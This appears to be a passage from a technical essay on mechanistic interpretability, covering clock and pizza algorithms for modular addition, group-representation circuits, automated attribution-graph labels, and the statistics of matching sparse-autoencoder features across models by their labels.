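Sun and Toneva call what two models might share an "interpretation" because they found that comparing algorithms without fixing a level of abstraction leads to absurd results. At one extreme, a model's interpretation could be its entire circuit, down to the individual weights, so two models with different weights could never be equivalent. At the other extreme, it could be a single step from the input to the right answer. All models that give the right answers would then be equivalent, including the sorting and counting models.

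They measure how coarse an interpretation *A* is by the greatest distance between any two circuits that implement it:

$$\kappa(A) = \sup_{F,\,F'} d(F, F')$$

Here *F* and *F′* range over the implementations of *A*. Under some assumptions about how activations relate to circuits, they prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most

$$\kappa(A_1) + \kappa(A_2) + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}$$

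where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations. With very coarse interpretations the first two terms are large, so even nearly identical activations guarantee little about whether the interpretations agree.

The practical test also requires the researcher to choose a level of comparison when making the variants. If only changes to irrelevant components count as harmless, then sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different algorithms. If the variants of an upward-sorting model could include downward-sorting ones, the test would tend to treat the two as the same. Labels require a similar choice. The label "text" would match every feature in a language model, while a complete record of a feature's activations would match almost none. A useful label is somewhere in between, and a researcher has to say how much variation it allows before a match means anything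 definite.

### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic are a good test of coarse labels, because researchers can try to work out the whole computation and check the label against it. One much-studied task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers *a* and *b* and must output the remainder *c* when their sum is divided by *n*. With *n* = 12, this is how hours add on a clock, so 5 + 7 gives 0.

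The coarse description has held up well. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the networks in seven studies arrange the numbers in a circle. For a frequency *k*, a network represents the number *a* roughly as the point

$$\big(\cos(\omega a),\ \sin(\omega a)\big), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

Networks usually do this for several frequencies at once. Researchers say the networks use Fourier features, named after the mathematical method of breaking a function into waves of different frequencies.

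In early 2023, Nanda and colleagues described a transformer that adds the two angles, like turning a clock hand by one amount and then by another. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that some networks instead average the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle, and work out the answer from the slice it falls in. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU layers can compute easily.

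The two algorithms predict different outputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the score that each frequency contributes to a possible answer *c*:

$$\text{clock:}\quad \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On a 12-hour clock face with *k* = 1, this factor is about 0.87 for 5 and 7. For 3 and 9 it is 0, because the two points are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the circle. A pizza network then has to rely on its other frequencies, while a clock network would not have this problem.

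If this account is right, the label "uses Fourier features" matches networks that use different algorithms. The difference in algorithms also seemed to be a counterexample to universality in one of the simplest settings available. The networks had learned the same task from the same data, and their designs differed mainly in whether attention was learned or fixed.

McCracken and colleagues reply that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number in that range with both remainders.

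In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining a few frequencies gives the right answer the highest score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of *n*. They tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs. Replacing neurons with the simple waves that the account predicts usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first.

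In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further, arguing that the networks supposed to be clocks are nearly the same as the pizzas. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In a clock network, the group's activity should trace a circle that depends only on the sum. But in a trained clock network from the 2023 study, they found the filled disc that the pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 percent of the variation. Its neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close, which the 2023 study had treated as the mark of a pizza.

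Results from hundreds of other networks were similar. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair of inputs activates each neuron most strongly, and the distribution of these pairs was almost the same in the two designs. They also prove that a clock cannot arise in the first layer if that layer's neurons have the simple wave form and treat the two inputs symmetrically. They present evidence that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions.

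This is strong evidence against a sharp division between clock and pizza networks, but some points still favour the 2023 account. Its two algorithms are mathematically distinct, and the difference had to be spelled out before anyone could check which one the networks learn. The remaining difference between the two designs is small but statistically significant. Later layers in deeper transformers also contain terms that depend on the sum *a* + *b*, which the clock algorithm computes.

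Whether all these networks learn the same thing also depends on the level of comparison. When a network receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, its first layer learns the surface of a doughnut rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as the same family because a linear projection turns the doughnut into the disc. But the doughnut keeps *a* and *b* separate, while the disc keeps only the sum of their points, so a researcher studying what information a layer preserves could reasonably count them as different.

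The label "uses Fourier features" was true throughout the dispute, so it could not help settle the disagreement. It is the right level of detail for predicting that a new network will arrange numbers in circles, but too coarse for predicting which sums a network will answer with the least confidence.

### Representations and cosets

A similar dispute concerns group multiplication, a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120.

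Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks learn such tasks by using representations in the mathematical sense. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, a network turns *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

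where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score is twice the clock score. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the output reduced the network's error on new examples by 70 percent.

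Chughtai and colleagues' results make perhaps the best case for comparing networks at the level of families. Every group has a fixed list of basic representations, and the networks always learned representations from that list. But which ones a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with its size and random seed. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the same features and circuits. A strict comparison of two such networks might find no circuit in common and miss that both learned representations from the same list.

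In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. They observed that each neuron responds in nearly the same way to all the elements in a block. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true of every network they examined, but that neither explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They proposed a third account that implies both. In it, the neurons of a circuit correspond to pairs drawn from a small set of vectors, and the matrices of one representation only reorder those vectors.

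Wu and colleagues tested these accounts by checking whether a program could use each one to prove a network's minimum accuracy without trying every input, which should be possible if the account captures how the network works. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Using their own account, the program proved nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of the networks, in roughly a third of the time it takes to test every input. It could guarantee nothing for most of the others, many of which differed from the account in identifiable ways. Using the coset account, it could guarantee nothing for any network.

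A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an account, because the program may have made assumptions that were too pessimistic. Interventions did not settle the matter either, because when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction. So a description can be true of every network and agree with interventions while leaving out how the network gets its answer.

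The finer account also helps explain why networks learn some representations more often than others, which the label "uses representations" does not. Two of the basic representations for this group use four-by-four matrices, yet networks learn one far more often than the other. In Wu and colleagues' account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and at least 100 for the rare one.

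### Automatic labels for attribution graphs

Researchers often use attribution graphs to study how the features active on a prompt influence one another and a large language model's output. To make a graph readable, they sort related features into named groups, which can take one to two hours by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this step in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini labeled each feature using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses, then sorted the labels into groups and named the groups. The features came from Gemma 2 2B and from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.

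A short label was the right level for prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", because the missing step was a place with a name. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas. The automatic labels included a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts of this kind. Switching the group off made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's strength made that answer more likely.

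Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the 1,885 group names the method produced.

| What the group name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
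| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The instructions probably contributed to this, because they limited names to five words, called for everyday vocabulary and had GPT-5 mini discard groups that described structure instead of a concept. Patel and colleagues think improving the describing and grouping steps could recover the two paths.

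The usual scores gave little sign of a problem. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, a language model given a group's description picked out the feature belonging to that group 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The groups were coherent, but they were organised around symbols rather than the calculation. If two models had groups called "digit tokens" and "say a number", the groups would match by label even if one model was adding and the other had memorised the sums.

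## How the count of shared features changes under stricter tests

The number of features that two models appear to share depends on the test for a match and on how many times the same feature may count. Both choices greatly affect the count when features are matched by label, because many features can have the same label.

### Three ways to count the same label

Suppose 40 features in one model and 25 in another are labeled "plural nouns". Counting the features in the first model that share this label with at least one feature in the second gives 40, and would still give 40 if the second model had only one such feature. Counting all possible pairs gives 40 × 25 = 1,000, while one-to-one matching gives at most 25.

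For whole dictionaries, let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the numbers of features with label $\ell$ in the first and second model. The three counts are

$$\text{with a partner} = \sum_{\ell:\,b_\ell>0} a_\ell, \qquad \text{pairs} = \sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell, \qquad \text{one-to-one} \le \sum_\ell \min(a_\ell, b_\ell)$$

Counting matching pairs can give a much larger number than counting features that have a partner. McCann found 235 distinct labels in a corpus of 722 features. If a second model had exactly the same list of labels, repeats included, all 722 features would have a partner, but the label frequencies would produce between 15,500 and 15,900 pairs.

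One-to-one matching would bring the count back to 722, but most of the pairs would probably be wrong. Even if every feature had one true counterpart with the same label, pairing features at random within each label would get only one pair right per label on average. The size of the group doesn't matter, because each of *n* features has a 1 in *n* chance of being paired with its counterpart. The expected total is 235 correct pairs out of 722, including only one of the 101 "plural nouns" pairs.

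The counting rule matters less when researchers match features by weights rather than labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained from different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M. They found the best one-to-one assignment twice, once from the encoder weights and once from the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 percent of features were shared, and letting several features have the same partner barely changed that figure. Few features are similar enough to the same partner to pass such a high threshold, whereas 40 features with identical labels all match a partner equally well.

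Some researchers therefore use the simpler rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the other dictionary, even if other features match the same one. Duplicates can still inflate this count. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a dictionary can contain several features for the same or similar concepts. Ognev and colleagues found two features for "United" in their shared dictionary and warn that the number of features overstates the number of concepts.

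### Agreement by chance

Some features will have a same-label partner even if the two models have nothing in common. Suppose that the second dictionary has *N* = 16,000 features and that each carries a given label with probability *p*, regardless of what the first model contains. The probability that at least one of them carries it is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

| How common the label is | Expected number in the second dictionary | Chance of at least one partner |
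|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 features | 16 | over 99.999% |
| 1 in 16,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 160,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

Larger dictionaries make chance matches more likely. If 1 in 16,000 features carries a given label, a dictionary of 131,072 features will contain at least one match by chance 99.97 percent of the time.

If labellers chose at random from 16,000 equally common labels, about 10,100 of the 16,000 features in the first dictionary would have a same-label partner. One-to-one matching would lower the count to about 7,600, nearly half the dictionary.

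Matching labels by meaning produces more chance matches because more labels count as the same. The language-model judge that Kaneko and colleagues used accepted only 2 percent of random pairs, but at that rate a feature would have about 320 chance matches in a dictionary of 16,000 features.

Shuffling the data and counting again, a common way to measure chance agreement, doesn't work here because all three counts depend only on how many features carry each label. If a researcher shuffles the second model's labels among its features, "plural nouns" might be assigned to a feature for base64 text, but the counts stay the same. The counts therefore don't show which feature corresponds to which.

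A better baseline would be a dictionary from an untrained network. McCann cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automated labels scored about as well for SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models as for SAEs trained on real ones. A researcher could label the untrained network's features and count how many features in the first model have a match there. If that count is nearly as high as the count for the real second model, the matches mostly reflect the text and the labeller's vocabulary.

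### How many same-label pairs are true counterparts

Most same-label pairs can be false matches even when a shared label is good evidence that two features correspond. Suppose a feature has one true counterpart among the 16,000 features in the second model. The counterpart has the same label with probability 0.8, and each of the other 15,999 features has it with probability 0.001. On average, the feature has 0.8 true same-label partners and 16 false ones, so only about 5 percent of same-label pairs (0.8/16.8) are true counterparts.

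The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. More generally, if a feature has a counterpart with probability *c*, the counterpart shares its label with probability *s*, and any other feature does so with probability *q*, then

$$\text{share of same-label pairs that are true} \approx \frac{cs}{cs+Nq}$$

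The example assumes that every feature has a counterpart. If only 42 percent do, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two SAEs, the share of true pairs falls to 2 percent.

The false-match rate *q* has the largest effect. If true counterparts always had the same label, the share in the original example would rise only from 4.8 to 5.9 percent. If unrelated features shared a label with probability 1 in 16,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the share would rise to 44 percent. Reaching 90 percent would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 180,000.

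The label still helps narrow the search. It raises a researcher's chance of picking the right partner from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 21. Testing only same-label pairs would cut the number of tests for the whole dictionary from 256 million to about 269,000, but it would miss a fifth of the true counterparts.

### What matched features show about their labels

The best evidence that labels correspond to features comes from a comparison that starts by matching the features themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They then paired the features of two of these SAEs one-to-one so that the total similarity between decoder directions was as high as possible.

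The matched pairs were then sorted into five groups by similarity. GPT-4.1 labelled each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most, and rated how alike the two labels in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 10. Each group's rating is the average over 20 pairs.

| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Matched pairs | Average label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
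| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

Among the pairs that Song and colleagues rated, two features usually got similar labels if their directions were similar and different labels if they weren't. The trend is strong, although the sample is small, at 20 pairs per group, and the same language model wrote and rated the labels.

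Song and colleagues rated only the 16,383 pairs that the assignment had already matched, out of about 268 million possible pairs, so their ratings do not show that features with similar labels are usually similar. The unrated pairs would include, for example, every mismatched pair of "plural nouns" features. In the base-rate example, true counterparts have the same label 80 percent of the time, yet 95 percent of same-label pairs are not counterparts. The same could be true of these SAEs.

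The published examples include one pair with similar labels but fairly different directions. One label describes mentions of the colour yellow, and the other describes the word "yellow" alone or in phrases about colour. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of the labels 9 out of 10, but the cosine similarity of the directions was below 0.58. A single example cannot show how common such pairs are. Finding out would require choosing pairs by their labels first and then comparing the features.

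A feature with an accurate label may still have no counterpart in another SAE. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a high detection score of 0.865, but the assignment paired it with a feature in the other SAE that had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs Paulo and Belrose trained tended to have better-scoring labels, but the labels of many features found in only one SAE also scored well.

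### A staged audit

A researcher who has counted label matches can estimate how many would survive stricter tests without testing them all. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Fix the rule for matching labels, and the thresholds for the later tests, before seeing any results.
2. Pick a random feature that has at least one same-label partner, and pick one of its partners at random. Repeat until the sample is large enough.
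3. Run both models on text that the labeller did not see, and keep the pairs whose activations are similar enough.
4. Ablate or steer both features in each remaining pair, and keep the pairs whose effects on the output are similar enough.
5. Put random pairs with different labels through the same tests, to see how often unrelated features pass.
6. Report the share that survives each stage, with an interval.

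The second step starts from features because a random draw from the list of pairs would overweight common labels. In the hypothetical comparison based on McCann's corpus, the label "plural nouns" accounts for 14 percent of the features but about 65 percent of the pairs.

If a share $\hat p$ of *n* sampled pairs passes, a standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

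The table shows invented results for a sample of 400 pairs.

| Test passed | Pairs | Share of the sample | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 400 | 100% | |
| Similar activations as well | 120 | 30% | 26 to 35% |
| Similar effects as well | 48 | 12% | 9 to 16% |

Large losses at both stages would not be surprising. In most of Lan and colleagues' comparisons, only 10 to 30 percent of the pairs matched by activation passed the filters. Ognev and colleagues found that effects agreed only partially, even in a dictionary they had trained to be shared.

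The 12 percent in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen same-label partner passes both tests. It is not the share of features the models have in common, because a feature whose first partner fails may match another feature with the same label. To estimate that share, the researcher has to test every same-label partner of each sampled feature. Suppose 72 of 400 features, or 18 percent, have at least one partner that passes both tests. If 10,000 features in the dictionary have a same-label partner, about 1,800 would count as shared, with an interval from roughly 1,450 to 2,200. Several of these features could have the same partner, so the researcher should also report a one-to-one count. The random pairs in step 5 matter more when every partner is tested, because a feature with 100 partners has 100 chances to pass by accident.

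The order of the tests also affects the result. Two features can have similar effects even though they are active on different words, like the features for "the" and "whose" that both made "aim" more likely. The audit would discard such a pair before testing its effects. Testing a small random sample of discarded pairs for similar effects would show how often this happens.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the choice of thresholds, so it helps to report results for several thresholds. It also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if 50 of them carry the label "plural nouns" and come from the same few groups of related features. Resampling whole labels instead of single pairs would usually give a wider and more accurate interval.

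An overall share can also hide differences between common and rare features. In Song and colleagues' comparison, matched features that were active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average decoder similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active features. A sample of mostly common features could therefore make two dictionaries look more alike than they are, so the audit should report results separately by activation rate.

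Two dictionaries trained on the same model can serve as a baseline, as in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba. If only 20 percent of features passed the audit in this baseline, a result of 18 percent between two models would be weak evidence that the models differ.

### When different wording hides a match

The audit starts from label matches, so it can't find counterparts with different labels. For example, a search for identical labels would miss one pair from the most similar group in Song and colleagues' study, whose labels GPT-4.1 rated 9 out of 10 for similarity. One label describes function definitions in code, at the point between the parameter list and the body. The other describes the opening curly brace of a function's body.

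A researcher can estimate how often differences in wording make a matching rule miss a match by labelling the same features twice and counting how often the rule rejects the two labels. Every rejection is a miss, because both labels describe the same feature. Van der Ben and colleagues have suitable data from their study of label scores. They labelled the same features from five random draws of activating passages and, separately, with two language models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. They also paraphrased labels, which would be the easiest case for the rule because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the original meaning.

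Kim and colleagues measured agreement between three labellers on every feature in their dictionary. Their method splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each labeller has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in group *k*, and $E_k$ is the number of labellers who contributed to it, the consensus score for three labellers is

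$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k-1}{2}\,W_k$$

Suppose two labellers write "the colour yellow" and "yellow objects", which fall into one group, and the third writes "clothing". The first group contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the second contributes 0, so the score is 1/3. It would be 1 if all three agreed. Kim and colleagues' labellers did not all receive the same evidence, so a low score could reflect different examples as well as different wording. The score is therefore a realistic guide to comparisons between dictionaries labelled by separate teams.

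A researcher can then use the estimated miss rate to correct the audit's count. Suppose the researcher labels 500 features twice and the rule accepts 400 of the pairs of labels, or 80 percent (95 percent interval 76 to 83). If the audit found 1,800 shared features, the corrected estimate is 1,800/0.8 = 2,250, so the rule missed about 450 because their labels were worded differently.

This correction is probably too small. Two labels for one feature describe the same activations, but counterparts in different models usually differ a little, so their labels have another reason to diverge. A more direct approach is to pair features by their activations and effects, without using labels, and then measure what share of the pairs the rule accepts. Song and colleagues did something similar with decoder directions but reported average ratings, and an average of 8.28 doesn't show how many pairs would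 pass a given cutoff.

A looser matching rule misses fewer true counterparts but accepts more false ones. The table applies the base-rate formula to three hypothetical rules, again assuming 16,000 features, each with one true counterpart.

| Matching rule | True counterparts accepted | Other features accepted | Candidates per feature | Share of candidates that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 11% |
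| Same meaning | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 16.8 | 5% |
| Related topic | 95% | 1 in 100 | 161 | 0.6% |

The loosest rule finds nearly all the true counterparts if the researcher tests every candidate, but it requires almost ten times as many tests as the middle rule. It also gives the most inflated count if the researcher counts label matches without testing them.
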